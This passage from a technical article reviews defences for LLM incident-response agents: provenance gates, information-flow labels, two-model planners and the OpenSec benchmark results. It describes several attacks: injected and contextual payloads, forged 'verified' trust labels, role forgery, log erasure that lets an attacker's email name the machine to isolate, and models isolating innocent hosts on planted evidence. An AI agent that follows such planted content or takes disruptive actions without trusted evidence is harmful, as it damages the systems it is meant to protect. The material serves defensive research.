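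Another experiment in the paper is more worrying. The researchers removed a piece of valid evidence and then restored the same fact in one of two ways: as a trusted record, or as an external note that could not authorise the action. They recorded the choices of a Qwen model and a Mistral model:

| Form in which the fact appeared | Errors |
|---|---|
| Missing | 58.7% |
| Restored as a trusted record | 6.1% |
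| Restored as an unauthorised external note | 7.7% |

The models gave the same answer in 96.9% of cases whether the fact came from the record or the note. The prompt in this test didn't state the policy, but adding it barely changed the scores. Even when the prompt ruled out external notes as evidence, a note raised the right answer's score 94.5% as much as a trusted record did.

The notes in this test were always true, so it doesn't show whether models would accept false notes as readily. Using a true note still counted as a failure in the paper, because the model had no authorised evidence for its answer. These results suggest that the models use a label mainly to choose between conflicting statements. If an untrusted statement is the only one that answers the question, the label does little to stop them from using it.

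An attacker can create that situation by erasing log entries or crowding them out. Suppose the attacker deletes H1's endpoint records before the agent reads them. The agent still has an alert that some machine is compromised, but no record that identifies H1. It has to name a machine in the isolation request, and the email still names H2, so the agent faces the same problem as in the baggage case.

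A test that always gives the agent complete logs would miss this weakness. A better test would remove each trusted source in turn and check whether the agent uses the email to fill the gap. Liao and colleagues counted a missing answer as an error, which suits tasks that have one correct action. But if an agent can't find H1's records, the test should reward it for stopping, reporting that they are missing, and asking a person to investigate.

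### How far these results apply

All five models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them, and none is among the strongest models of 2026. Calculating the main score requires the model's probability for every token of a chosen answer, which the makers of closed models generally don't provide. Liao and colleagues therefore tried a weaker yes-or-no test on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, checking whether removing unauthorised information shifted the answer more on tasks where the open models had seemed most dependent on it. It did for GPT-4o-mini but not for GPT-4o. Both models are old, and the test measures something different from the main score, so the results are weak evidence about newer systems.

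More capable models will probably do better, but they may improve more at refusing injected commands than at doubting false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never issued the injected command in *LogJack*, while the larger Gemini model in Canale's study still accepted some false explanations.

The error rates also can't be used to predict how often a working agent will fail, because every task deliberately included conflicting information and involved a single decision rather than a long investigation. None of the tasks came from incident response. Some of the competing statements, such as the one about cancelling an order, sound like instructions, so the test doesn't completely separate believing a statement from obeying it.

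Even people found it hard to decide what counted as authorised. Three outside annotators used the researchers' guide to label 2,400 combinations of information and decision, and their agreed labels matched the original ones only 78.9% of the time. A company that writes "only verified evidence may justify isolation" should expect its own analysts to disagree about some cases, and a model can't reliably follow a rule that the people who wrote it apply inconsistently.

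### Forged labels

Liao and colleagues controlled the lines of text that served as markers in their experiment, but in a real case the attacker also writes part of the prompt. Message roles don't distinguish an email from a proxy log, so a more precise label usually has to go inside the message as ordinary text, next to the attacker's text.

The attacker can therefore end the email with text that looks like a new item, labeled "Trust tier: verified" and containing an invented endpoint record that shows malware on H2. The real label at the top still marks the email as untrusted, but the model has to work out that this label applies to the whole email, including the fake item. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, tags and a warning gave the model no protection against a similar trick when it labeled logs.

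Attackers can forge roles in the same way. *When Context Gets Root* describes ChatInject, an attack that imitates conversation formatting to make tool output look more privileged, and Phantom, which causes similar confusion in retrieved documents. It argues that models learn to give more influence to text with a privileged tag, so a wrong tag gives the attacker that influence. Training a model to respect labels therefore makes forged labels more useful to attackers. In Liao and colleagues' main test, a competing statement had nearly twice the effect with a trusted marker as with an untrusted one, which roughly indicates how much a successful forgery might gain.

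Careful formatting makes forgery harder. OpenAI advises developers to put untrusted material in a special block where one is available, and otherwise to use a structured format such as JSON. When software encodes an email as JSON, it adds a backslash before each quotation mark in the email, so a program reading the result can't mistake the attacker's text for the end of the email. A language model doesn't apply such rules exactly, though. Edelman and colleagues found that it also relies on whether text looks like the real formatting.

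The harness could also add a random code to each genuine label and tell the model to ignore labels without it. An attacker who couldn't see the code would have trouble guessing it, but the model would still have to check it every time. The code would help the model recognise a genuine label but not decide how much weight to give it.

A model can also lose or misplace labels without any forgery. When it summarises a long case, it may drop the word "untrusted" or attach "verified" to the wrong sentence. The harness can avoid this problem by storing an integrity label outside the text, where neither the attacker nor the model can rewrite it.

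## Enforcing trust levels outside the model

Ordinary software can enforce trust labels at three points in the agent loop. It can remove untrusted text before the model reads it, pass that text to a second model with restricted output, or let the main model read everything and check each action it requests. The last method uses a provenance gate, which blocks an action unless the evidence behind it is trusted enough. In the example incident, the three methods would work like this:

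| Situation | Remove the text | Use a second model | Check the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The notice accuses H2 | The main model never sees the accusation | The main model can pass on H2's name, but the isolation tool rejects a name that came from an email | The model may ask to isolate H2, and the gate refuses |
| The endpoint log shows an unfamiliar program on H1 | The model can isolate H1 | The model can isolate H1 | The gate finds the log entry and allows the isolation |
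| Other employees may have received the link to A | The model doesn't know the email had a link | The second model extracts the link, and ordinary code searches for it | The model reads the link and searches for it |
| The email asks its reader to close the case | The main model never sees the request | The second model has no tool for closing cases | The model may close the case, unless the gate covers that too |

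Removal protects best against the email but loses the most evidence. A second model keeps the email available for narrow questions, though somebody has to think of the questions. A gate loses no evidence and requires the fewest changes to the agent, but it checks only the actions the agent requests. If a cover story leads the model to conclude that H1 is harmless, the model makes no request, so the gate has nothing to check.

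### How integrity labels spread

The rules for integrity labels go back to a model that Kenneth Biba published in 1977. Biba's rules stop unreliable data from flowing into reliable data, much as secrecy rules stop secret data from flowing to people without clearance. In the strict version, a program may not read data below its own integrity level or write data above it. A looser version lets the program read anything, but its level falls to that of the least reliable data it has read. An incident-response agent couldn't read the phishing email under the strict version, while under the looser one it could read the email but would lose the authority to isolate machines.

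*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to language-model agents. Its basic scheme has two integrity labels, trusted and untrusted, and anything that combines the two is untrusted. The paper also describes a more detailed label that lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When software combines two pieces, it merges their lists, so the label on a sentence built from the proxy's timestamp and the User-Agent lists both the proxy and the attacker as possible authors.

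*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) gives each value a tag with three parts: the set of sources O that contributed to it, its trust level τ, and a set of obligations B that are still unresolved. When software combines two values, the tags merge as follows:

merge(⟨O₁, τ₁, B₁⟩, ⟨O₂, τ₂, B₂⟩) = ⟨O₁ ∪ O₂, min(τ₁, τ₂), B₁ ∪ B₂⟩

When two values are merged, the result keeps every source and every obligation, and takes the lower of the two trust levels. An average would not work, because nine trusted log lines and one email would average out as mostly trusted even though the email could supply the one word that matters, such as the name of the machine to isolate. Under the merge rule, a value's trust can never be raised by ordinary processing, only by an explicit certificate for a particular use.

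For a language model, the software can't tell which parts of the prompt influenced the output, so it has to assume that all of them did. In the example incident, this has a drastic effect:

1. The prompt starts with the company's instructions and an analyst's request, both trusted.
2. The agent fetches an alert about H1 and the trusted fields of H1's endpoint log. The prompt is still trusted.
3. The agent fetches the email. The whole prompt is now untrusted.
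4. The model asks to isolate H1. Because the request came from an untrusted prompt, the request is untrusted too.

Costa and colleagues use a policy that allows a consequential tool call only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. This policy would protect H2, but it would also stop the agent from isolating H1, even though the endpoint log alone justifies isolating H1.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points out that a summary of many steps takes the lowest label of any of them, so one email makes the whole summary untrusted. It suggests summarising trusted and untrusted steps separately or tracking the source of each claim. Costa and colleagues mention another approach, by Siddiqui and colleagues, which works out which messages influenced a response and then regenerates it from those messages alone. If the email made no difference to the request to isolate H1, the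 regenerated request could be trusted.

### Keeping untrusted text in a second model

The programmer Simon Willison proposed keeping the main model's prompt trusted by using two models. One plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while the other reads that text but has no tools. Debenedetti and colleagues built on this design in their 2025 system, CaMeL. *CaMeLoT* (2026) extends their work and explains how CaMeL divides the job.

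The planning model receives only the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and calls the tools. When a step in the plan requires information from an email, the second model extracts it and the interpreter stores it as a variable. A command injected into the email can affect what the second model extracts, but it can't add a step to the plan.

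The split alone does not protect the data in each step, so an attacker who can't make the agent isolate a machine might still change which machine a planned isolation applies to. CaMeL therefore tags every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the tool, the arguments and their tags against a policy that allows or denies the call. For example, the policy can allow the isolation if the plan takes the machine's name from the alert and deny it if the name comes from the email.

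This suits tasks that a planner can lay out in advance, but incident response often can't be planned that way. A plan for H1 could fetch the alert, query the endpoint log and isolate the machine if an unfamiliar program has connected to a domain linked in a recent email. Such a plan is close to a playbook and has the same weakness.

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of tool calls solves it whatever the data are. Forwarding the three latest emails to a colleague is data-independent, because the agent can pass them on without reading them. Choosing between H1 and H2 is data-dependent, because the right action depends on what the logs contain, so a planner that never sees any results can't do it.

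Their own system, FIDES, lets the planner see as much as possible. When a tool returns a structured record, FIDES checks each field's label, shows the planner the fields that are at least as trusted as the current prompt, and replaces the others with variable names. For a proxy record, the planner could therefore read the time, internal address and domain of a completed connection, but would see only a name such as "user_agent_1" in place of the User-Agent. It would see almost none of the email.

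The planner can still use a hidden value as an argument without reading it. The policy can set a separate requirement for each argument. For example, when the agent sends a message, the recipient has to be trusted but the text doesn't. A company could also allow untrusted text in a ticket's description but not in the name of a machine to isolate. The planner can also inspect a hidden value, but this makes its prompt untrusted.

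### Letting a narrow value through

FIDES also lets the planner ask a second model a question about a hidden, untrusted value and specify the type of answer, such as yes or no, or one item from a list. The software forces the answer into that type. The answer is still untrusted, but its label also records its type, and a policy may accept it because it can carry so little information.

A yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n items carries at most log₂ n bits. A choice among 256 machines therefore carries at most eight bits, which is far too little for an injected command but enough to name H2.

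The size of an answer is a poor measure of the harm it can do. If the answer to "Does this email ask the recipient to download a file?" only determines whether the agent searches for downloads, a false answer makes the agent waste a query or miss a lead. But if a "yes" to "Does this email show that H2 is infected?" isolates H2, an attacker can get H2 isolated by controlling that one bit. Restricting an answer's type protects against injected instructions but hardly at all against planted evidence, so the policy must also depend on what the answer will authorise.

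### Results of FIDES and later work

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated tasks such as handling email and bank payments, some of which contain injected instructions. With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack. Without policy checks, every planner they tested, including FIDES, let practical attacks through. The security therefore comes from the policy, and hiding values mainly lets the agent get more done under that policy.

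With the policy on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks on average than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more when both used OpenAI's o1. With the policy off, the extra steps of hiding and querying values lowered the success rate by 6.3% compared with the basic planner. Both models are old, and the gain from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that stronger models handle hidden variables better. The tests don't show how FIDES would perform in incident response, where the right action depends on evidence and attackers write much of that evidence.

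Costa and colleagues prove that their label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that changing the secret data doesn't change what an outsider sees as long as the sequence of tool calls stays the same. But the secret data may influence which sequence the agent chooses, and an outsider might learn something from that. The proof concerns leaks of secret data and doesn't address whether trusted data are true.

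Later work has mainly tried to make such systems easier to verify and less restrictive. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) criticises the choice of Python, because features such as dynamic typing and exceptions make it hard to analyse a plan before running it. It points to languages whose compilers check information flow. *CaMeLoT* adds temporal logic, which can express rules about the order of events, so that software can verify a plan in advance. A company could use such a rule to require an agent to query the endpoint log before isolating a machine.

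*The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* checks each argument separately, much as FIDES does, using a contract for each argument of each tool. The check takes little computation, because the amount grows only in proportion to the number of arguments and the size of their tags. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) keeps the two-model design because keeping untrusted data out of the planner's prompt allows more flexible policies.

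### Agent-Lock's gate

Addington designed Agent-Lock specifically for incident response, and it works mainly by checking actions. The model reads the logs, although the software first removes or neutralises text that looks like an instruction. The model then has to express each action in a fixed format. A request to isolate H1 might look like this:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Action type | Isolate host |
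| Target | H1 |
| Justification | Downloaded program is connecting to A |
| Risk level | High |
| Precondition | Malicious traffic confirmed; source: endpoint sensor; record 5592; confidence 0.95 |
| Rollback plan | Reconnect H1 |

The preconditions are the facts that must be true for the action to be justified. Each one is a structured record, not a sentence, so software can check its parts. A rule engine compares the request with the company's lists of machines, accounts and approved maintenance work, and returns one of three verdicts: allow, block or refer to a person.

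For H2, the two most important rules are the trust threshold for disruptive actions and the absolute block on disrupting the company's most critical assets. A machine missing from the asset list counts as most critical, so the engine won't isolate a critical server that someone forgot to list, but it also won't isolate an unlisted laptop that is infected.

The design also limits sequences of actions, because several steps that look harmless can do serious damage together. One rule refers the agent's request to a person after more than three medium-risk actions within 60 seconds. Another blocks any sequence that would cut off the systems that supply logs or check identities.

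Addington's experiment covers the check on single actions, but not these rules for series. It uses the 50 synthetic incidents, with five runs of each. Twenty contain real threats, 15 contain unusual but harmless activity, ten contain injected instructions, and five contain spoofed logs that implicate the company's own machines. The comparison is between GPT-4 with no guardrail, with a check of the request's format only, and with Agent-Lock:

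| Measure | No guardrail | Format check only | Agent-Lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct action against a real threat | 98% | 96% | 94% |
| Wrong action on harmless activity | 14% | 10% | 0% |
| Wrong action on injected or spoofed logs | 22% | 18% | 0% |
| Valid actions rejected | Not applicable | Not applicable | 6% |

The format check makes little difference because a harmful request can be well formed. Agent-Lock prevented all the wrong actions but also rejected 6% of valid ones. Its checks added an average of 54 milliseconds, while the model took two to five seconds.

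Addington then turned off the provenance check for the ten injection cases, and eight of the injections succeeded, while none had succeeded with the check on. This strongly supports checking provenance, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. Eight cases are more than half of the 15 with injected or spoofed logs, yet the format check alone let through wrong actions in only 18%. Agent-Lock without its provenance check still has its other rules, so it should do at least as well as the format check alone.

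The test is also small. With no failures in 15 distinct adversarial cases, the true failure rate could be as high as about 18% at 95% confidence. Repeating each case five times shows the result is stable but doesn't add new kinds of attack.

### What a sound gate must look up

The sample code in Addington's paper has a serious flaw. The policy for blocking an IP address reads the source's name from the first precondition in the request and looks up that source's trust score. But the model wrote the request, including the source's name. If the model follows an instruction in an injected log entry to block B's address and give the endpoint sensor as the source, the policy will look up the sensor, find a high score and allow the block.

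A model could name the wrong source without any attack on the software. It could also do so by accident, for instance by citing the endpoint log when the claim came from the email. The confidence value in the request has the same problem, because the model chose it.

The request does contain something more useful, a reference to a particular record. A sound gate would use it as follows:

1. Look up the record in the harness's own list of tool results. If the list doesn't contain it, treat the evidence as untrusted.
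2. Read the source and the field from that list, and ignore what the request says about them.
3. Check that the record is about the target of the action.
4. Check that the record supports the stated precondition.

*Agent-Sentry* (2026) follows the first step. It builds a graph with the user's request and every tool call as nodes, and links each argument to the calls that supplied its value. If a source doesn't match any node, the system treats it as adversarial. The graph also shows how many untrusted retrievals in a row led to a value. Two or more suggest laundering, which is what happens when the mail-sorting agent copies the notice about H2 into a ticket and the incident-response agent then reads the ticket.

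The list has to come from calls that the harness actually made. In a test described in *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, a single planted line made a simple provenance check miss most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. The check relied on provenance text inside the tool's output. Matching each result to the call that produced it fixed the problem.

*PACE* (2026) applies the same principle to permission. The company assigns each piece of data an origin, anything derived from it inherits that origin, and authorisation has to come through a channel that untrusted material can't write to. *PACE* also searches the agent's requests for protected values that the model may have disguised by re-encoding. The search covers a fixed set of encodings and misses paraphrases, translations and values split into fragments. For instance, it could recognise an encoded copy of H2's name,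 but not the paraphrase "the machine that exchanges invoices".

The last of the four steps is the hardest. H2 has a genuine endpoint record, which shows only its usual invoicing software. A gate that stopped after the third step would accept this record as trusted evidence about H2 and allow the isolation, even though the record is a reason not to isolate H2. Ordinary code can check the content for simple preconditions, such as whether the sensor flagged a program as unfamiliar. If the precondition needs interpretation, a model has to judge it, and the attacker may be able to mislead that model too.

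### Testing whether an action is still justified

*PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that decides whether to carry out an agent's next action, partly by judging the action as if the untrusted instructions had never been there. The system divides what the agent reads into trusted observations, which come from the user and the company running the agent, and external observations, which include all tool results. An action is admissible if trusted observations authorise the operation and its target, but its other arguments may come from either kind.

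Suppose a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains an instruction to pay account C instead. The agent is allowed to take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient.

PROVISO doesn't apply this rule directly. It trains a small neural network, with 17.4 million parameters, on examples with known outcomes. On one of its benchmarks, ToolSafe, a language model first answers four questions about each proposed action:

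- Is it within the scope of the user's request?
- Do its arguments come from the request or from data needed to carry it out?
- Are the request and its effect permitted?
- Would the same action still be justified by the request after removing untrusted instructions?

The network takes the answers as part of its input and estimates the probability that the action is unsafe. On ToolSafe's 707 test calls, it missed one of 340 unsafe calls and blocked five of 367 safe ones. The best competing system missed 33 and blocked 20. On AgentDojo, PROVISO chose between two complete attempts at a task and did not use the four questions. Seven of 2,516 attacks succeeded.

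These figures are impressive, but they measure the whole system, not the removal question alone. Yan and colleagues trained a separate network for each benchmark and did not test attacks designed to fool PROVISO. The model that answers the four questions also reads the untrusted text, so an attacker might influence its answers. The markers for trusted and external text contributed little on a benchmark of malicious add-ons, where removing them changed the overall score by less than one point.

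The removal question would catch an email that tells the agent to isolate H2, but not the false notice, because the notice contains no instruction to remove. A designer could extend the question to removing all untrusted text. Isolating H2 would then have no support, but the logs would still justify isolating H1.

PROVISO's rule for targets also fits incident response poorly. An analyst usually asks an agent to investigate an alert without knowing which machines the investigation will lead to. If the request alone could authorise a target, the agent could rarely isolate a machine it discovered itself. Trust tiers solve this by giving tool results different trust levels, so an endpoint log can justify a target that an email can't.

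### Filters and action lists in security monitoring

Companies can also combine a filter before the model with strict limits on what the model may request. In *Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy*, Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues (2026) built such a system for security monitoring. A proxy between the monitoring software and the model makes one model call to check the input for injected instructions, a second to get the answer, and a third to check the answer for private data.

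They tested it with 200 attacks, which they made by placing harmful requests from published collections in realistic log entries. They disguised the text of some attacks, for instance by encoding it. A 14-billion-parameter model recognised 25.0% of the attacks without the proxy and 94.5% with it. The proxy wrongly blocked one of 1,000 harmless log lines. The median time per call rose from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds, which is tolerable for an incident that takes minutes but too slow for approving logins.

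To save time, Koutidis and colleagues had a smaller model screen the entries first. The median time fell to 0.18 seconds, but the system caught only 58% of the attacks. Adding a simple pattern search for the disguises added almost no delay and raised the proxy's detection rate slightly, to 95.0%. None of these tests included cover stories or false accusations, which contain nothing for an injection filter to find.

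The other half of the system limits the model to a short list of actions, such as blocking an IP address, stopping a process or disabling an account. The model supplies only the action and its argument, and ordinary software writes the command. Before sending it, the software checks that the action is on the list, that the argument has the right format, and that the command contains no dangerous characters.

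In a live exercise with 54 alerts, the model proposed 41 actions. In 36 of them, it correctly proposed blocking the attacker's address. In one, it proposed stopping a process but gave the wrong kind of identifier, which the format check would have rejected. In the other four, it proposed blocking an address when it should have proposed disabling an account. All 41 actions needed manual approval and nobody approved them, so the exercise doesn't show how the system performs on its own.

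The format check stops an attacker from inserting a command into an argument. It doesn't help H2, because "isolate H2" uses an approved type of action and a correctly written name.

### A fixed rule that applies before the model

All these gates check the actions an agent proposes, but an agent can also do harm by dismissing an alert. Canale's complete pipeline limits which alerts the triage model can dismiss by withholding the most suspicious ones from it.

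Rare and severe signals go straight to analysts, as does any alert with a risk score of at least 0.9. The model reviews only the rest, and the confidence rule from the earlier tests limits which of those it may close.

Canale tested the pipeline on three simulated two-day periods with 209 attacks. The detection software found 127 of them. Of these, 102 reached analysts whatever the model concluded. Whether the other 25 reached analysts depended on the model, and with Gemini 4 all of them did. False alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day.

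The model was still unreliable and closed 109 alerts that contained evidence of attacks. But each attack still had at least one open alert, because the software had raised several about it, on different people or machines. The adaptive attacker from the earlier experiment targeted seven attacks and got the model to close an alert in two of them, but each attack had another alert that the attacker couldn't influence.

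On three new simulated periods, however, Gemini 4 lost four attacks. Canale concludes that the perfect result was due to the first three periods, not the pipeline. Seven attacks are also too few to show that cover stories no longer work.

The fixed rule explains only part of the result. On one simulated period, the same model kept 37% of all attacks with alerts from simpler detection software and 67% with alerts from the pipeline's software, at the same number of false alarms. The better software gave the model clearer alerts and more of them for each attack. The limits on what the model could close added about two percentage points across the three periods.

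The rule also doesn't help against an attack that the software never detects. The pipeline detected 88% of attacks of the types Canale had used to tune its detection rules, but only 17% of attacks of other types.

This approach works because refusing to close an alert sends it to an analyst, which is fairly safe. A false accusation against H2 would also go to a person instead of leading straight to isolation. But the pipeline doesn't specify when an automatic agent may isolate a machine, so a company that wants fast containment still needs a gate for that action.

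### True labels on false statements

Suppose a gate performs all four checks, but an intruder has taken control of H2's endpoint sensor and makes it report that an unfamiliar program has connected to A. The agent reads the notice in the email and queries H2's endpoint log. The record exists, the harness fetched it, it came from a verified source, it concerns H2, and it supports isolation. Every label is correct, so the gate allows the action even though the sensor's report is false.

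A gate can also fail when the record is true. If the attacker's program makes H1 connect to B, a precondition such as "an infected machine contacted this domain" is true of B, and the gate lets the agent block the company's billing firm. The rule is at fault because it treats contact with an infected machine as proof that a domain is malicious.

*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes between checking where a claim came from and checking whether it is true when it discusses what an agent may store in its memory. Software can check the source by following fixed rules. Checking the truth requires a separate way of finding the right answer, such as a test suite for code, and remains an open problem without one. *PACE* has a similar limit, because it relies on the company to declare which actions reliably cut off an untrusted influence, and no automatic check can confirm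 that the declaration is true.

Incident response rarely has anything like a test suite, and the closest substitute is independent corroboration. In the compromised-sensor case, the proxy log would show no connection from H2 to A, so a gate that required matching records from the sensor and the proxy would block the isolation of H2. If the intruder also controlled the proxy, the gate would allow the isolation and log it as fully supported by verified evidence.

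## What counts as a grounded action

A gate can only enforce a written definition of justified action. Under the simplest definition in use, an action is grounded if the agent fetched trusted evidence about the target before acting. Barnes uses this definition in OpenSec to measure how carefully incident-response agents behave. The two models that scored best on this measure also took a wrong containment action in almost every incident, which is a good reason to examine what the definition leaves out.

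### An OpenSec incident

Each OpenSec episode is a simulated break-in with a default limit of 15 steps. A scenario file sets out what really happened and supplies a timeline of emails, alerts and log entries. The attacker works through five fixed stages:

1. Send a phishing email.
2. Use the stolen credentials.
3. Move to another machine.
4. Access data.
5. Try to send the data out.

A second language model plays the attacker. It can choose between some alternative routes, but ordinary software limits it to moves that are valid at its current stage. The software can store the attacker's choices and replay them, so an agent that takes the same action at the same point gets the same response. The attacker keeps advancing unless the agent contains it, so the evidence changes during the investigation.

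The agent has three tools for investigating (query the logs, fetch an email, fetch an alert), three for containment (isolate a host, block a domain, reset a user) and one for submitting a final report. Only executed actions count towards the containment score, so the agent gets no credit if it writes in its report that someone should isolate a machine but never calls the isolation tool. Ordinary software compares each action with the scenario file, so no model has to judge the result.

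Every piece of evidence has a source and a trust tier. A profile assigns each type of source to one of the three tiers, similar to the fixed table for the example incident. Barnes does not state which types of source count as trusted, or whether corroborated evidence is good enough.

Every scenario also includes injected text. Crude payloads are obvious orders to ignore earlier instructions. Contextual payloads look like normal security material, such as a fake advisory or log entry. Complex payloads use several steps or languages. The false notice about B and H2 would be a contextual payload.

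The collection has 160 training scenarios and 60 test scenarios. Barnes divides the test scenarios into 20 trivial, 20 easy and 20 standard ones, but also says the main test uses 40 standard scenarios. If only 20 exist, the 40 episodes per model must include repeats, and the results depend on at most 20 distinct incidents.

### EGAR in a short episode

OpenSec's three main measures of restraint are:

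- **Evidence-gated action rate (EGAR):** the share of containment actions that came after the agent had fetched trusted evidence about the target.
- **False-positive rate:** the share of episodes with at least one wrong containment action.
- **Time to first containment:** the number of the step at which the agent first contains something.

EGAR is measured per action and the false-positive rate per episode, so an agent that takes nine correct actions and one wrong one in every episode has a false-positive rate of 100%.

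An episode of the example incident might go as follows, if the logs count as trusted and the email does not:

| Step | What the agent does | Trusted evidence about the target first? | Right target? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches the alert about H1 | | |
| 2 | Fetches the email | | |
| 3 | Searches the proxy log for A and finds H1's connection | | |
| 4 | Blocks A | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Reads H1's endpoint log | | |
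| 6 | Isolates H1 | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | Blocks B | No | No |
| 8 | Reads H2's endpoint log, which shows only invoicing software | | |
| 9 | Isolates H2 | Yes | No |
| 10 | Resets the employee's account | No | Yes |
| 11 | Submits the report | | |

Three of the five containment actions followed trusted evidence about their target, so EGAR is 60%. The time to first containment is 4, and the episode counts as a false positive.

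The agent gets credit for isolating H2, even though the log it had just read was a reason to leave H2 alone. Resetting the account was the right thing to do, but the agent gets no credit for it because it never looked at the sign-in log.

The score also depends heavily on the table of trusted sources. If the mailbox counted as trusted, the email would be trusted evidence about B, and EGAR would rise to 80%. If a message addressed to the employee also counted as evidence about the employee's account, EGAR would be 100%, even though the agent's actions had not changed. Anyone comparing EGAR between two systems therefore needs to know which sources counted as trusted for each.

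A broad search can raise the score too. If the agent had fetched the whole proxy log at step 3, including H2's ordinary traffic with B, that one query would have returned trusted records that mention A, B, H1 and H2. Every later action against them would then have counted as evidence-gated.

### Results for eight models

Barnes tested four models: GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 and DeepSeek 3.2. The project's leaderboard, *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* (2026), added Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 by 9 February 2026, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 Codex by 19 February. Each model went through 40 episodes. The last column, explained below, shows how often contextual payloads caused a violation.

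| Model | EGAR | Episodes with any containment | Episodes with a false positive | Mean step of first containment | Contextual violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72.2% | 100% | 92.5% | 9.8 | 42.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62.6% | 100% | 97.5% | 7.8 | 45% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 54.2% | 92.5% | 65% | 9.0 | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 42.9% | 75% | 57.5% | 8.6 | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 39.2% | 62.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 20% |
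| GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 100% | 82.5% | 4.1 | 25% |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35.2% | 97.5% | 60% | 4.3 | 15% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 26.7% | 52.5% | 45% | 10.6 | 25% |

All eight models identified the real threat when they acted. Their mistakes came from also acting against targets they should have left alone.

Sonnet 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 have the lowest false-positive rates, partly because they often took no containment action. Kimi acted in 21 episodes and made at least one mistake in 18 of them (86%). Sonnet 4.5 acted in 25 and made at least one mistake in 18 (72%). GPT-5.2 Codex had the lowest rate by this measure, with mistakes in 24 of the 39 episodes in which it acted (62%).

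Models that waited longer before acting did not tend to check more. Across the eight models, the rank correlation between average time to first containment and EGAR is only about +0.04. Kimi, for example, had one of the latest average times and the lowest EGAR. An agent can spend ten steps reading about other machines before it isolates one it has never looked up.

With 40 episodes, a false-positive rate of 45% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31% to 60%. The first version of the paper gave different figures, so citations of OpenSec results should include the paper's version. *The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* lists settings that may have limited some models' performance: replies had a limit of 600 tokens, and no model was asked for extra reasoning. Kimi reasoned by default, while Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.5 used no reasoning tokens. OpenSec has no published results for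 the stronger models released since February 2026.

### Violations by payload class

A violation occurs when an agent that has seen injected text makes a tool call containing material from it, such as a domain that appeared nowhere else. Crude payloads caused violations in at most 7.5% of cases for any model. Complex payloads caused them in 15% of cases with Opus 4.6, 10% with Sonnet 4.6, and none with Sonnet 4.5. Contextual payloads were the most effective, with violation rates from 15% to 45%.

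Sonnet 4.6 produced this result even though it never issued the exact injected command in *LogJack*. The two tests measure different things, but a model that reliably refuses a planted command may still act on a planted name. This fits Canale's experiments, where plausible explanations worked better than orders.

The violation rate is only a rough measure of deception, because the software looks for text that matches the injected text. Barnes defines a violation as a tool call with matching parameters and does not limit it to containment. Taken literally, that definition would count it as a violation when an agent read a planted domain name and then sensibly looked it up in the logs. The measure could also miss a successful false accusation. H2 and B are real parts of the company's network and appear in its own logs. If the software counts only names that appear solely in the injected text,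 isolating H2 would be a false positive but not a violation.

### Why checking first does not prevent mistakes

*The OpenSec Incident Response Calibration Index* shows both EGAR and false positives, but it ranks models by EGAR and uses false positives only to break ties. On the February figures, this puts Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 at the top, even though they made mistakes in more episodes than any other model.

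Across the eight models, EGAR and the false-positive rate tend to rise together, with a rank correlation of about +0.68. This is weak evidence of a real connection, because with eight models a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. Without the two Claude 4.6 models, the correlation falls to about +0.29. Some of it also reflects how often each model acted, because it is about +0.40 when the false-positive rate covers only episodes with a containment action.

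The different units make it hard to tell how badly EGAR fails. OpenSec also reports the ratio of wrong to correct containment actions, which was 0.39 for Sonnet 4.6. If that ratio pools all the episodes, about 28% of the model's actions were wrong (0.39/1.39). The share of its actions that lacked trusted evidence was also about 28%. These could in principle be the same actions, in which case every action Sonnet took with trusted evidence was correct, even though it made mistakes in 92.5% of episodes.

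That can't be true of Opus 4.6. Its ratio was 0.79, so about 44% of its actions were wrong, but only 37% lacked trusted evidence. So at least 7% of all its actions were wrong despite an earlier check, which is about one in nine of the actions that passed. The real number could be much higher. Reporting the error rate separately for actions with and without earlier evidence would be more informative, and the published episode traces should allow it.

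Errors are to be expected even after a check, because a model can ignore the record it fetches, misread it, or fetch one that has no bearing on the action. Step 9 of the worked episode is worse than any of these, because the record contradicts the action and still counts in its favour.

OpenSec's published traces suggest that some models choose targets partly from habit. GPT-5.2 repeatedly isolated the machine the attacker could move to next, and blocked harmless domains whose names suggested a billing service or a staff portal. These targets are plausible in general but were wrong in those episodes. All eight models also began their investigations with nearly the same sequence of log query, alert and email, whatever the scenario. If a model has already decided to block the billing domain, looking it up first raises the model's EGAR without improving its decision.

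### Influence and support

An action's history contains several different links between evidence and decision, and EGAR measures none of them directly. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, reviewed 71 works on recording and explaining what agents do. They represent an agent's run as a graph, in which the nodes are pieces of content or steps and the edges are nine kinds of relation. The ones that matter most here are:

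| Relation | What it means | How to establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A step took in a piece of content | Read the harness's log |
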